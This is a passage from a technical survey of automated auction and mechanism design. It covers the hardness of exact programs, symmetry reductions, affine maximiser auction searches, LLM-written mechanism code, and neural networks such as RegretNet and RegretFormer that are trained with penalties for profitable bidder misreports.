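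This matters mainly with several items, where requiring DSIC can reduce the seller's revenue. To guarantee DSIC, the designer has to impose truthfulness at every profile of the rivals' reports, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody knows a general compact formulation for this. They also prove that finding the best DSIC auction is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem, when many bidders compete for two items and all values are independent draws from the same list of possible values. In the same setting, an algorithm can find the best BIC auction in time polynomial in the number of bidders and the length of the list.

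When the list has only two values, however, Liu and colleagues' explicit auction makes the program unnecessary. It ranks bidders by how many items they alone value highly. Each item goes to the highest-ranked bidder who values it highly. The seller offers the items that no one values highly together to the top-ranked bidder, or keeps them if that bidder's count is too low. In Yao's example, with two bidders and values of 1 or 2, if one bidder values both items at 1, a rival who values at least one at 2 gets both for 3. This rule earns the 3.125 mentioned in the previous section.

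### Where the interim form stops working

The method of Cai and colleagues relies on additive values. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two items and values either at 1. Giving the bidder one item at random is worth 1. Giving it both items or neither, with equal probability, is worth only 1/2, although its chance of getting each item is 1/2 in both cases. The designer can fix this by never giving a bidder more than one item, but then the items can no longer be handled separately.

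Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2015), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, show that this obstacle is fundamental. Under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no usable exact counterpart of Border's conditions exists for bidders who each want one item, for bidders who each want a particular pair of items, or even for a yes-or-no decision about a public project.

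Their argument for public projects starts with n people who each value a bridge at either 0 or a known amount aᵢ, with equal probability. By Myerson's theory, the revenue-maximising rule is to add aᵢ for everyone who reports that amount, subtract it for everyone who reports 0, and build if the total is positive. For amounts of 1, 2 and 3, this earns 1.5 on average. Calculating this average exactly for n people is #P-hard, even though the rule is trivial to apply. If Border-like conditions existed, the interim program could be used to compute the average far more easily than complexity theorists believe possible.

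The result rules out an exact interim program but not a good mechanism. For the bridge, the designer already knows the optimal rule and can estimate its revenue by sampling. Gopalan and colleagues note that in many other settings, approximate versions of Border's conditions lead to mechanisms that are nearly BIC and nearly optimal.

*The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2012) proves that finding an optimal mechanism for many items is #P-hard, even with a single additive buyer whose values for the items are independent. The result holds when each item has only two possible values and the mechanism can be described in any form that lets a computer sample its outcomes efficiently. This is consistent with the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, which runs in time polynomial in the number of types. Fifty items with two values each give about 10¹⁵ types,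 although the values and their probabilities fit on a page.

The problem can stay hard even when the mechanism must be simple. Chen, Matikas and colleagues found in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (2017) that the best deterministic mechanism is #P-hard to compute even when the designer knows that it consists of one price per item and one for the whole bundle. With a fixed number of items, it can be computed in polynomial time. If bidders are not additive, the problem can be hard even with few types. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg's *Understanding Incentives* (2013) gives such cases, in which an item adds less value the more items a bidder already has.

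### Using symmetry

Symmetry can shrink DSIC programs as well as BIC ones. The earlier trick mixed a mechanism with a version in which the agents swap roles, and it also works for items that the prior treats alike. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) uses this idea to turn any truthful mechanism into one that respects every symmetry of the prior and earns the same revenue. The designer then needs only one entry for each group of profiles that differ only in the names of interchangeable agents or items.

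An auction with three bidders, ten items and two possible values per item for each bidder has about 1.07 billion type profiles. If the items are interchangeable, profiles differ only in how many items have each of the eight possible combinations of the three bidders' values. That leaves 19,448 distinct profiles and reduces the number of DSIC constraints from 3.3 trillion to about 9.7 million. If the bidders are interchangeable too, only 3,790 profiles remain.

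Symmetry helps much less on a fine grid with few items. With two bidders and two items, there are only four ways to relabel the bidders and items, so the program shrinks by a factor of at most four. Since its size grows with the sixth power of the number of values per item, exploiting symmetry could raise that number from 38 to about 48 in a program as large as the GPU record.

Daskalakis and Weinberg prove that symmetry yields the exact optimum in polynomial time when each item has a fixed number of possible values and either the number of bidders or the number of items is fixed. With few bidders, the items must be interchangeable, though a bidder's values for them may be correlated. With few items, the bidders must come from the same population, which is often realistic because auction houses rarely have a separate prior for every bidder. The method also allows a few distinct groups of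 bidders or a few kinds of items.

Symmetry can also be combined with the interim form. In *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2012), Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg restrict the averages to those that treat items alike, which leaves a problem with far fewer dimensions. Outside auctions, *Online Mechanism Design for Information Acquisition* (2023) groups equivalent combinations of agents' signals and proves that the mechanism can treat all combinations in a group alike without loss. The resulting set of mechanisms has a polynomial-size description.

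### Adding constraints and columns as needed

When no compact form exists, the designer can still avoid writing out the whole program. *Constraint generation* starts with a few truthfulness constraints, solves the program, searches the solution for profitable lies and adds the constraints that rule them out. It repeats these steps until no profitable lie remains.

This suits DSIC auctions, which have far more constraints than variables. With two bidders, two items and 50 values per item, there are 31 billion constraints and about 38 million variables. In a linear program, no more constraints than variables are needed to determine the optimal value, so more than 99.8% of the truthfulness constraints are unnecessary, but it is difficult to find the ones that matter. Each full search for profitable lies takes about 31 billion comparisons, which a computer can make without storing the constraints,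 but the number of rounds is hard to predict. Until the last round, the solution's revenue is only an upper bound, and bidders can still profit from some lies under its mechanism.

*Column generation* does the same for variables. It starts with a few possible allocations at each profile and adds others that could improve the objective. Every intermediate mechanism is truthful, so the designer can stop early and use it. Column generation helps most when bidders have complicated values for bundles and the number of allocations is the main problem.

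Conitzer's thesis chapter, *Automated Mechanism Design*, recommended such techniques after its largest linear programs ran out of memory. The chapter's solver wrote out every constraint, so the running times reported earlier include no savings from these techniques.

### One agent, no payments

For a deterministic mechanism with one agent and no payments, the thesis chapter replaces the integer program with a search over sets of outcomes. The search marks each outcome in turn as available or unavailable. At every step, it computes an upper bound on the designer's value. To do this, it gives each type the outcome the designer likes best among those that are not ruled out and that the type likes at least as much as every outcome already marked available. The search abandons a branch if the bound is no better than the value of the best mechanism found so far or, with an IR constraint, if some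 type has no acceptable outcome left.

Adding an individual rationality constraint reduced the search's advantage over CPLEX 8.0, and the trend on bartering problems suggested that CPLEX might outperform it on larger instances. A designer should therefore try a current solver before writing a specialized search algorithm.

### Describing outcomes issue by issue

With additive bidders, a randomised mechanism needs probabilities only for each item, not for each allocation. The thesis chapter extends the same reduction to any decision made up of several issues, provided that the agents' utilities and the designer's objective are sums over those issues. The program then needs only the probability of each option on each issue. Suppose two bidders compete for a flight, a hotel stay, a phone and a pager. The flight and the hotel are worthless without each other, and the phone reduces the value of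 the pager, but neither pair affects the value of the other. The four items can be allocated in 81 ways, and treating each pair as one issue with nine options reduces the number of probabilities per profile from 81 to 18.

The designer still has to handle all issues in one program, because an outcome on one issue can discourage lies about another. For randomised mechanisms, this program is polynomial in the size of the compact description for any fixed number of agents. Deterministic design remains NP-complete.

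### A checklist for exact solutions

An exact solution is worth attempting if the setting matches one of these rows. In all but the last two rows, the designer must accept lotteries.

| Features of the setting | What to solve |
|---|---|
| BIC is enough, types are independent, values are additive, and each bidder has at most a few thousand types | the interim program with Border's conditions |
| DSIC is required, with two or three bidders and at most about 100 types each | the full linear program |
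| Few bidders, many interchangeable items, few values per item | the symmetric program, for either BIC or DSIC |
| Many bidders from one population, few items, few values per item | the symmetric program, for either BIC or DSIC |
| Few agents with few types, and many separate issues | the linear program with probabilities for each issue |
| Additive bidders whose values all come from the same two-value distribution, with DSIC required | nothing: use the explicit auction |
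| One agent, no payments, a deterministic mechanism and a few dozen outcomes at most | an integer program or the search over sets of outcomes |

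## Searching within a family of truthful auctions

When no exact program fits the setting, a designer can give up guaranteed optimality and still keep exact truthfulness. The designer chooses a parameterized family of auctions whose members are all DSIC and individually rational, then searches for the parameters that yield the most revenue. The search needs no truthfulness constraints because every auction in the family is already truthful, and it needs no grid because it can estimate revenue from sampled type profiles with continuous values.

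### Affine maximiser auctions

The usual choice is the family of *affine maximiser auctions* (AMAs), which goes back to a 1979 paper by Kevin Roberts. Before seeing any bids, the seller fixes

- a list of allocations, which may include lotteries;
- a weight wᵢ > 0 for each bidder;
- a bonus λ(a), positive or negative, for each allocation a on the list.

Once the bidders have reported their values, the auction chooses the allocation a* that maximises

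Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ(a) + λ(a)

and charges bidder i

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ)·[maxₐ (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ·vⱼ(a) + λ(a)) − (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ·vⱼ(a*) + λ(a*))].

If all weights are 1, all bonuses are 0 and the list contains every deterministic allocation, this is VCG. Honesty is optimal for the same reason as in VCG. Subtracting the payment from bidder i's value gives the utility

(1/wᵢ)·[Σⱼ wⱼ·vⱼ(a*) + λ(a*)] − (1/wᵢ)·maxₐ (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ·vⱼ(a) + λ(a)).

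As before, an honest report maximises the first term, and no report affects the second. The difference is never negative, because including bidder i's own value cannot lower the maximum. This holds for any weights, bonuses and allocations that the seller chooses without looking at the bids, so the auction remains truthful even if a poor search reduces revenue.

Suppose there are two bidders and one item, both weights are 1, and the only bonus is λ₀, which applies when the seller keeps the item. Bidder 1 wins if v₁ exceeds both v₂ and λ₀, and then pays the larger of the two, so λ₀ acts as a reserve price. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, setting λ₀ = 1/2 gives Myerson's optimal auction.

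An AMA may need unequal weights when bidders' values follow different distributions. If bidder 2's value instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, the virtual values are 2v₁ − 1 and v₂ − 1/2. An AMA with weights 2 and 1, and bonuses of −1 and −1/2 for selling to bidder 1 and bidder 2, again reproduces Myerson's auction.

With several items, bonuses can also favour bundles. Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B at 0.9 and 0.3, and bidder 2 values them at 0.4 and 0.7. VCG splits the items and collects 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the seller adds a bonus of 0.5 to every allocation that gives both items to one bidder, bidder 1 wins both (1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, against 1.6 for the split) and pays (1.1 + 0.5) − 0.5 = 1.1. Revenue rises by 0.4, but the total value of the allocation falls from 1.6 to 1.2.

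With three bidders and ten items, there are about a million deterministic allocations, each with its own bonus. *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions* (Likhodedov and Sandholm, 2004) proposed a smaller family, the *virtual valuations combinatorial auctions* (VVCAs). A VVCA attaches a bonus to each pair of a bidder and a bundle, regardless of who gets the other items, so there are only 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 bonuses. A bonus of −p for giving a bundle to a bidder with weight 1 ensures that this bidder never gets the bundle for less than p.

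The bonuses can differ from bundle to bundle, but each bidder must have the same weight for every bundle. Likhodedov and Sandholm proved that an auction is not truthful in general if a bidder's weight varies by bundle.

### How the search developed, 2004–2023

Likhodedov and Sandholm used hill climbing, which adjusts the parameters as long as estimated revenue rises. Revenue changes continuously with the parameters, but it can have many local peaks. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine which of two settings of a bonus earns more, even given the bidders' values. For small auctions, they therefore started the climb from every point of a fine grid of parameters. For larger ones, they recommended starting from VCG, so that the result is no worse than VCG.

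The gains were largest when bidders differed in how they valued the items. In one test, bidder 1 valued each of two items between 1 and 2, and bidder 2 valued each between 1 and 5. For either bidder, the two items together could be worth up to 1 more or less than the sum of their separate values. Revenue was 2.85 under VCG, 4.20 under the best VVCA and 4.21 under the best AMA.

Later researchers either guided the search or shrank the family. Sandholm and Likhodedov (2015), in *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions*, used economic insights to narrow the search and found the highest revenues then known for deterministic mechanisms in the settings they tested. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Mixed-Bundling Auctions with Reserve Prices*, kept only four parameters for two items: a reserve for each item, one for the pair, and a bonus for selling both to the same bidder. They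 could then calculate the best values directly.

*Computationally Feasible Automated Mechanism Design* (Guo and Conitzer, 2010) describes a general procedure in which the designer chooses a family of mechanisms with adjustable parameters, optimises within it, and then analyses how far the result falls short of the best mechanism outside it. Guo's thesis, *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design* (2010), applies this procedure to three problems, one of which is returning VCG payments to the bidders when there is no seller to keep them. A bidder's refund may depend only on the others' bids, since it could otherwise give the bidder a reason to lie. Total refunds must not exceed what VCG collects.

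Suppose four bidders compete for two identical units and each wants one. The two highest bidders win and each pay the third-highest bid. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, VCG collects 0.8 on average. Guo considered refunding each bidder an amount that is linear in the others' sorted bids. If only two bidders bid above zero, VCG collects nothing, so nobody can get a refund. This rules out a fixed refund and any refund based on the highest or second-highest of the other three bids, leaving only a share of the lowest. When all four bid 1, VCG collects 2, so that share is at most half. Refunding half the lowest of the others' bids returns 0.5 on average, the most of any linear rule without negative refunds.

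Gradient training made it possible to search larger families. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) uses it to adjust both the allocations on the list, including lotteries, and their bonuses. Gradient methods require revenue to change smoothly, but the auction jumps from one allocation to another. Training therefore replaces the highest-scoring allocation with an average of all the allocations, weighted exponentially by score. The finished auction chooses the highest-scoring allocation, so it is exactly DSIC.

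The table gives the revenues that Curry and colleagues list for two bidders and two items with uniform values between 0 and 1. VCG earns 0.667.

| Auction | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Separate Myerson auctions for each item | 0.833 |
| Both items as one bundle | 0.839 |
| Deterministic AMA from Sandholm and Likhodedov's search | 0.862 |
| Randomised AMA, trained by gradients | 0.868 |
| Tang and Sandholm's four-parameter auction | 0.871 |

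The auction started with 4,096 random allocations but after training used at most ten, all deterministic. The long list seems to help mainly by making good starting values more likely. When Curry and colleagues retrained only the surviving allocations from their original starting values, revenue averaged 0.870, compared with 0.772 for equally short lists with new random starting values.

Lotteries did raise revenue in a setting designed to favour them, with four items and two bidders who each wanted only one item. The worst of eight randomised AMAs earned 1.87, while the best of eight deterministic ones earned 1.46. But with five bidders and ten items, several attempts failed to earn more than separate Myerson auctions.

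*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network, AMenuNet, to produce the weights, bonuses and allocations. Its inputs are identity numbers or public features of the bidders and items, never the bids, so the resulting auction is always DSIC. The transformer architecture can process any number of bidders and items, and reordering them only reorders the results. AMenuNet needs only a short list of allocations, such as 512 instead of a million for three bidders and ten items. In one auction, it learned a reserve price on its own by giving a large bonus to selling nothing.

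With uniform values, AMenuNet earned 10% more than separate Myerson auctions for two bidders and five items, 5% more for three bidders and ten items, and 1% more for five bidders and five items. The network can run auctions of sizes it has not trained on, but not reliably. In a setting with two bidders and public features, a network trained on five items earned 2.20 on ten items, compared with 2.39 for one trained on ten. The network trained on five items earned only 0.12 on two items, compared with 0.43 for separate Myerson auctions.

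### How many samples the search needs

Truthfulness does not depend on the samples, but the revenue estimate does. A search that tries many parameter settings may pick one that happens to do well on the sampled profiles and worse on real bidders. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many profiles are enough to prevent this. Suppose revenue always lies between 0 and H, and the search chooses each of P parameters from g possible values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within ε of true revenue for every setting at once if the number of samples K satisfies

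K ≥ H²/(2ε²)·(P·ln g + ln(2/δ)).

The number of samples that is enough thus grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For two bidders and two items (H = 2), with an error of 0.01, 95% confidence and 100 values per parameter, about 440,000 profiles are enough for the four-parameter auction. For three bidders and ten items (H = 10), with an error of 0.05 and a bonus for every deterministic allocation, the formula gives about 97 billion. Since 2016, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik have studied how many samples are enough when the parameters are continuous.

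These are worst-case figures, and a designer who can easily generate profiles does not have to meet them. Duan and colleagues drew 32,768 new profiles at every training step and evaluated the finished auction on 100,000 profiles. For a single finished auction, the formula does not depend on P. With two items and values between 0 and 1, 100,000 fresh profiles are enough to estimate its revenue to within 0.009 with 95% confidence. A designer with only a few hundred past bids cannot do this and should prefer a family with few parameters.

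### Charging for what rivals' bids reveal

AMAs do poorly when bidders' values are correlated. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one item and two bidders, where v₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and v₂ = 1 − v₁. The seller can work out each bidder's value from the other's bid, offer the item to the bidder with the higher value at that value, and earn 0.75 on average. Bidder 1's price is then 1 − v₂, which falls as v₂ rises, but in a deterministic AMA a winner's price can never fall when a rival bids more. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.5.

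Sun and colleagues add a fee to each bidder's AMA payment that depends only on the others' bids. Since a bidder cannot influence its own fee, the auction remains DSIC. In the example, the seller can run a second-price auction without a reserve and charge bidder 1 a fee of 1 − 2v₂ whenever v₂ is below 1/2. Bidder 1 then wins and pays v₂ + (1 − 2v₂) = 1 − v₂, its full value.

If the fee is too high, a bidder can end up with a loss, which violates individual rationality (IR). Training penalises such losses, but in the experiments some bidder still made a loss in between 0.5% and 4% of test profiles. Sun and colleagues therefore let any such bidder withdraw, receiving and paying nothing. This restores IR at every profile and keeps truthful reporting optimal, because a report that maximises a bidder's utility also maximises the larger of that utility and zero.

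Sun and colleagues compared the result with VCG, AMenuNet and a network for correlated bidders applied to each item separately. Even after withdrawals, it earned more than all three in each of the twelve settings. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 1%, with five bidders and weak correlation, to 15%, with two bidders and strong correlation. They left out GemNet because it was complicated to implement for several bidders, so the comparison doesn't include the strongest known DSIC method for independent values.

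For five bidders and five items, training with the extra fee took 1 hour 55 minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for AMenuNet. Unlike truthfulness, the IR guarantee before withdrawals depends on the samples. Sun and colleagues prove that, with the AMA parameters fixed, the gap between the average loss on the samples and the true average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. They also warn that under such fees, bidders with the same values pay different amounts, and that bidders who understand the fees may collude to lower them.

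### Mechanisms written as code

A list of allocations and bonuses is easier to inspect than a neural network, but it is not a formula. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, had language models write the central rule of a mechanism as a short Python function. A program scored each function on sampled bids, and the best ones went into the prompt for the next attempt.

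The model's code may reward lying, so hand-written code repairs every function before scoring. For a single item, the repair lowers the winner's bid step by step from the maximum and sets the price at the point below which the function would no longer choose that bidder. If the winner's actual bid is below this price, the item stays unsold. The price depends only on the others' bids, so bidding honestly is optimal, up to the size of the steps. Every repaired function is truthful, just as every AMA is, but a badly written function loses revenue in the repair.

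The method worked best on the refund problem with four bidders and two units. The repair lowers refunds until they never exceed the VCG payments, and it sets each bidder's reduction without using that bidder's own bid. The language model's best function returned 0.584 on average, compared with 0.494 on the same samples for the best linear rule, which refunds half the lowest of the others' bids. The gain therefore came from using a nonlinear function. A neural network returned 0.625, and a function written to imitate the network returned 0.592.

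For one item and two correlated bidders, the code earned 0.3857, the same as Myerson's auction, while RegretNet, a neural network that is only approximately truthful, earned 0.3878. Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models could rediscover Myerson's virtual value. GPT-3.5 Turbo found the formula after about 200 attempts. Stronger models wrote it in one or two, apparently from memory, so their success is weak evidence that they can solve new problems. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the method can do now.

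A harder limit is that someone has to invent the repair for each problem. The revenue and refund experiments both involved one item or identical units, where a bidder's type is a single number and truthfulness comes down to a price threshold. There is no such simple test for auctions of several different items.

### What the family leaves out

The main objection to these searches is that the best auction may lie outside the family. Roberts proved that if agents can have any value for any outcome, including outcomes that affect only others, every truthful mechanism is an AMA. The theorem does not apply to auctions in which bidders care only about what they themselves receive, as they normally do. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan showed in 2003 that, under some further conditions, truthful auctions must still be "almost" AMAs, which behave like AMAs when values are high enough. Likhodedov and Sandholm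 took this as support for the family, but Curry and colleagues think better auctions outside it probably exist in most settings.

A single-item example supports Curry and colleagues' point. Let bidder 1's value v₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let bidder 2's value v₂ be at most v with probability v², for v between 0 and 1. The virtual values are 2v₁ − 1 and 1.5v₂ − 1/(2v₂), so in Myerson's auction a curve separates the profiles where bidder 1 wins from those where bidder 2 wins. A deterministic AMA cannot reproduce this curve because its boundary is always a straight line.

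The loss can still be small. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, the best retrained AMA of Curry and colleagues earned 0.872. That is close to the 0.876 earned by GemNet's auction, which is not an AMA, and about 2% below the proven upper bound of 0.892.

Some of the shortfall comes from the search rather than the family. With three bidders whose values for one item are exponential with mean 3, the best auction is an AMA with a reserve of 3, but AMenuNet earned 0.4% less. With a single buyer, an AMA is a list of bundles and lotteries with prices, and a long enough list can approximate any truthful mechanism. In one such setting with two items, AMenuNet fell 1.6% short of the optimum. Longer lists and more restarts can reduce this loss.

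In return, the search takes little compute, and truthfulness is guaranteed for every possible value, not only grid points. An exact program for five bidders and five items, with ten values per item, would need 10²⁵ type profiles, while AMenuNet trains on the same auction in under two hours. Networks that are only approximately truthful often earn a little more, though some of that revenue may come from violations of truthfulness. Separate Myerson auctions are also DSIC and take almost no time to compute, so a designer should always compute them too and use whichever earns more on fresh samples.

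## Training a network with a penalty for profitable lies

The best auction may fall outside every family that guarantees truthfulness. To search more widely, a designer can train a neural network that can represent almost any allocation and payment rule, adding a penalty to the training loss whenever bidders could gain by lying. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng et al., 2019) introduced this approach with RegretNet. Like AMenuNet, RegretNet handles continuous values without a grid, but its auctions are only approximately DSIC.

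### How the training works

RegretNet consists of two networks, which both take all the reported values as input. One computes the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the other computes the payments. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of type profiles from the prior.
2. For each bidder in each profile, start from a false report and change it step by step in the direction that raises the bidder's utility fastest. The bidder's true values and the other reports stay fixed.
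3. Calculate the average revenue from honest reports, and the average amount that each bidder would gain from the lies found in step 2. These gains are the estimate of regret.
4. Adjust both networks to lower a loss that combines revenue and regret.
5. From time to time, raise the penalty on any regret that remains.

Suppose a bidder values a single item at 0.8, its rival reports 0.3, and the winner pays its own report. A truthful report earns the bidder nothing, and each cut of 0.1 adds 0.1 to its gain while it still wins. Four such cuts bring the report to 0.4 and the gain to 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. A search that started at 0.2 would get stuck, because the bidder loses at that report and at slightly different ones. RegretNet's allocation probabilities change smoothly with the reports, which makes a search less likely to get stuck this way.

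Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 profiles in batches of 128, for up to 80 passes. Each of the 400,000 or so updates included 25 steps of searching for each bidder's best lie, so the search takes up most of the computation. When they replaced the search with 100 random lies per profile, training was about four times faster and worked equally well on small auctions, but it left more regret with ten items, where random lies rarely come close to the best one.

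### Feasibility and participation by design

The allocation network must never give out more than one unit of an item. For each item j, it computes a score sᵢⱼ for every bidder i and a score s₀ⱼ for keeping the item. A *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

zᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(s₀ⱼ) + exp(s₁ⱼ) + … + exp(sₙⱼ)]

With scores of 2 and 1 for two bidders and 0 for the seller, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They add up to 1 whatever the scores.

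The payment network doesn't output an amount of money. It outputs a fraction fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of the expected value of its allocation according to its own report bᵢ:

pᵢ = fᵢ·Σⱼ zᵢⱼ·bᵢⱼ

If the bidder reports a value of 0.8, wins with probability 0.665 and is charged a fraction 0.6 of its expected value, it pays 0.319 on average for an expected value of 0.532. An honest bidder therefore never expects a loss, even if training goes badly. The seller can also prevent losses after the draw by charging the same fraction of the value of the items the bidder wins.

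For bidders who each want only one item, the network computes one softmax over bidders and another over items, and uses the smaller of the two probabilities as the chance that a given bidder gets a given item. The probabilities for each item, and for each bidder, then sum to at most one. By a standard theorem, a table of such probabilities can be implemented as a lottery over one-to-one assignments.

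Truthfulness is harder to build into the network than feasibility or IR because it depends on how the network's outputs at different profiles compare, while the other two each concern one profile at a time. With several bidders and several items, RegretNet can only discourage lies by penalizing them in the loss.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The loss is

−revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ·regretᵢ + (ρ/2)·(Σᵢ regretᵢ)².

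Each λᵢ is a penalty per unit of bidder i's regret, and ρ sets the strength of an additional quadratic penalty. After every 100 batches, training raises each λᵢ by ρ·regretᵢ. Raising the λᵢ this way is called the *augmented Lagrangian* method.

A simplified case with one bidder shows why the multiplier λ is necessary. Suppose each unit of regret R adds 3 units of revenue, λ starts at 0 and ρ is 100. The part of the loss that depends on regret is −3R + 50R², which is smallest at R = 0.03. The update then sets λ to 100 × 0.03 = 3. The new term λR cancels the −3R, leaving 50R², which is smallest at R = 0. Without λ, reducing regret even to 0.001 would take a ρ of 3,000, and very large penalties can make the optimisation numerically unstable.

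RegretNet came close to the known optimum in all five single-buyer problems that Dütting and colleagues tested, even though real revenue does not rise linearly with regret and gradient training can stop at a poor local optimum. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, it earned 0.878 with an average regret below 0.001 per bidder, compared with 0.862 for the best deterministic AMA that Sandholm and Likhodedov's search had found. Dütting and colleagues thought it very unlikely that so little regret explained the difference. A later result from GemNet supports their view in this case, since its auction earned 0.876 and is exactly DSIC.

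### The 69-hour linear program

Dütting and colleagues also compared RegretNet with an exact linear program (LP) for two additive bidders and three items, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave the LP five possible values per item, solved it with Gurobi, and rounded each test profile to the nearest profile on this grid.

| Method | Revenue | Regret | IR violation | Computing time |
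|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP with five values per item | 1.53 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 69 hours |
| RegretNet | 1.291 | below 0.001 | 0 | about 9 hours |

Regret and IR violation are averages per bidder. With finer grids, the LP did not finish within a week.

The LP's higher revenue of 1.53 assumes that bidders report honestly and accept losses, so it is not an advantage. Rounding makes some bidders pay more than their items are worth to them, and others could gain by misreporting. Repaying the losses would cost the seller 2 × 0.027 = 0.054 on average, but if the bidders facing losses stayed away instead, the seller would lose their entire payments. The experiment did not measure what the seller would earn after bidders reacted in these ways.

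Several things weaken the comparison as evidence against linear programming. It covers one setting, and five values per item is a very coarse grid. Rounding down would have prevented the IR violations. The program also had a separate entry for every profile. Using the fact that the bidders and items were interchangeable could have made it up to twelve times smaller.

The solver and hardware date from 2019. The program had about 4 million constraints and at most about 31 million nonzero coefficients. Deza and colleagues' GPU solver has since handled a program with 40.8 billion nonzero coefficients. Ten values per item would require about 16 billion, well below that record, but nobody has shown that the GPU solver works well on auction programs.

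Simple auctions are harder for the network to beat than the LP. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) reports that selling all three items as one bundle in a Myerson auction, which is exactly DSIC and quick to compute, earns 1.278. After nine hours of training, RegretNet earned only 1% more, and some of that gain may come from the remaining regret.

### What the training sample guarantees

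Training RegretNet, like searching for AMA parameters, can overfit the sample. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the sample is large enough, average revenue and regret on new profiles are, with high probability, close to their sample averages for every auction the network can represent. Their bound on the gap shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of profiles, and grows with the square root of the product of the number of parameters and the number of layers.

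The guarantee is too loose to confirm a regret of 0.001. The networks for two bidders and two items have two hidden layers of 100 nodes each, with about 22,000 parameters in total. For 640,000 profiles, the main term of the bound is about √(2 × 22,000/640,000) = 0.26, before a logarithmic factor and unspecified constants. Tests on fresh profiles are better evidence, but they will also underestimate regret if the search misses the best lie.

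### Making the penalty easier to set

RegretNet's penalty schedule has five settings: the starting values of λ and ρ, the amount by which ρ rises, and how often each of them changes. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, showed how much RegretNet's results depend on these settings. In an auction with five bidders and ten items, RegretNet earned 6.749 with the schedule designed for that auction, but 4.768, about 30% less, with the schedule designed for one bidder and two items. The reverse swap was worse, because using the large auction's schedule with one bidder and two items produced revenue of 0.332 and regret of 0.018, although an exactly truthful auction can earn 0.549.

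Rahme and colleagues replaced the schedule with a fixed loss based on a result for a single buyer. If a mechanism has average revenue P and average regret R, the seller can turn it into a menu and discount every price by a fraction η. By the argument given earlier for discounted grid menus, the seller then earns at least (1 − η)(P − R/η). The best discount is η = √(R/P), which gives an exactly truthful mechanism with revenue of at least

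(√P − √R)².

This formula also gives a way to compare mechanisms. One with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01 is guaranteed revenue of at least 0.81 after the repair, while one with revenue of 1.01 and regret of 0.02 is guaranteed only about 0.75. Rahme and colleagues therefore minimise −(√P − √R) + R, where the final R slightly favours low regret and speeds up training. For several bidders, similar repairs exist under BIC, but nobody knows whether the formula holds under DSIC, so there the loss is only a rule of thumb. In the LP comparison, √P − √R is at least 1.09 for RegretNet's auction and 1.04 for the LP's, so RegretNet's is better by this rule, even without counting the LP's IR violations.

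ALGnet also trains a "misreporter" network to predict the best lie for any profile of bidders' valuations, so training no longer has to search for each lie from scratch. ALGnet's revenue was 0.879 with two bidders and two items and 6.781 with five bidders and ten items, almost the same as RegretNet's. Its main advantage was needing much less tuning.

Ivanov and colleagues instead let the designer set a regret budget as a share of revenue. The penalty on regret rises automatically when regret exceeds the budget and falls when it is below. They also introduced RegretFormer, a network whose *attention layers* compare each bid with the others for the same item and from the same bidder. As in AMenuNet, the order of bidders and items makes no difference. The table compares revenue for uniform values under two budgets with revenue from the better of two exactly truthful options, a separate Myerson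 auction for each item or one for the whole bundle.

| Bidders, items | Myerson | RegretNet, 0.1% budget | RegretNet, 0.01% budget | RegretFormer, 0.1% budget | RegretFormer, 0.01% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.544 | 0.572 | 0.551 | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| 2, 2 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.825 | 0.908 | 0.861 |
| 2, 3 | 1.278 | 1.317 | 1.249 | 1.416 | 1.327 |
| 2, 5 | 2.188 | 2.339 | 2.121 | 2.453 | 2.339 |
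| 3, 10 | 5.312 | 5.590 | 5.020 | 6.121 | 5.745 |

With the tighter budget, RegretNet earned less than a Myerson auction in every setting with more than one bidder. RegretFormer earned more in all of them, but it needs more parameters and takes longer to train.

The looser budget of 0.1% can raise revenue by more than 0.1%. With one bidder and two items, both networks earned about 4% more than the optimum of 0.549, with an average regret of less than 0.001. This is possible because the formula for a single buyer contains the square root of regret, which is much larger than regret when regret is small. With two bidders and two items, RegretFormer earned 0.908, which is also above the proven ceiling of 0.892 for DSIC auctions.

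The results under the tighter budget are therefore more informative. RegretFormer earned about 2% more than AMenuNet, which is exactly DSIC, with two bidders and five items, and about 3% more with three bidders and ten items.

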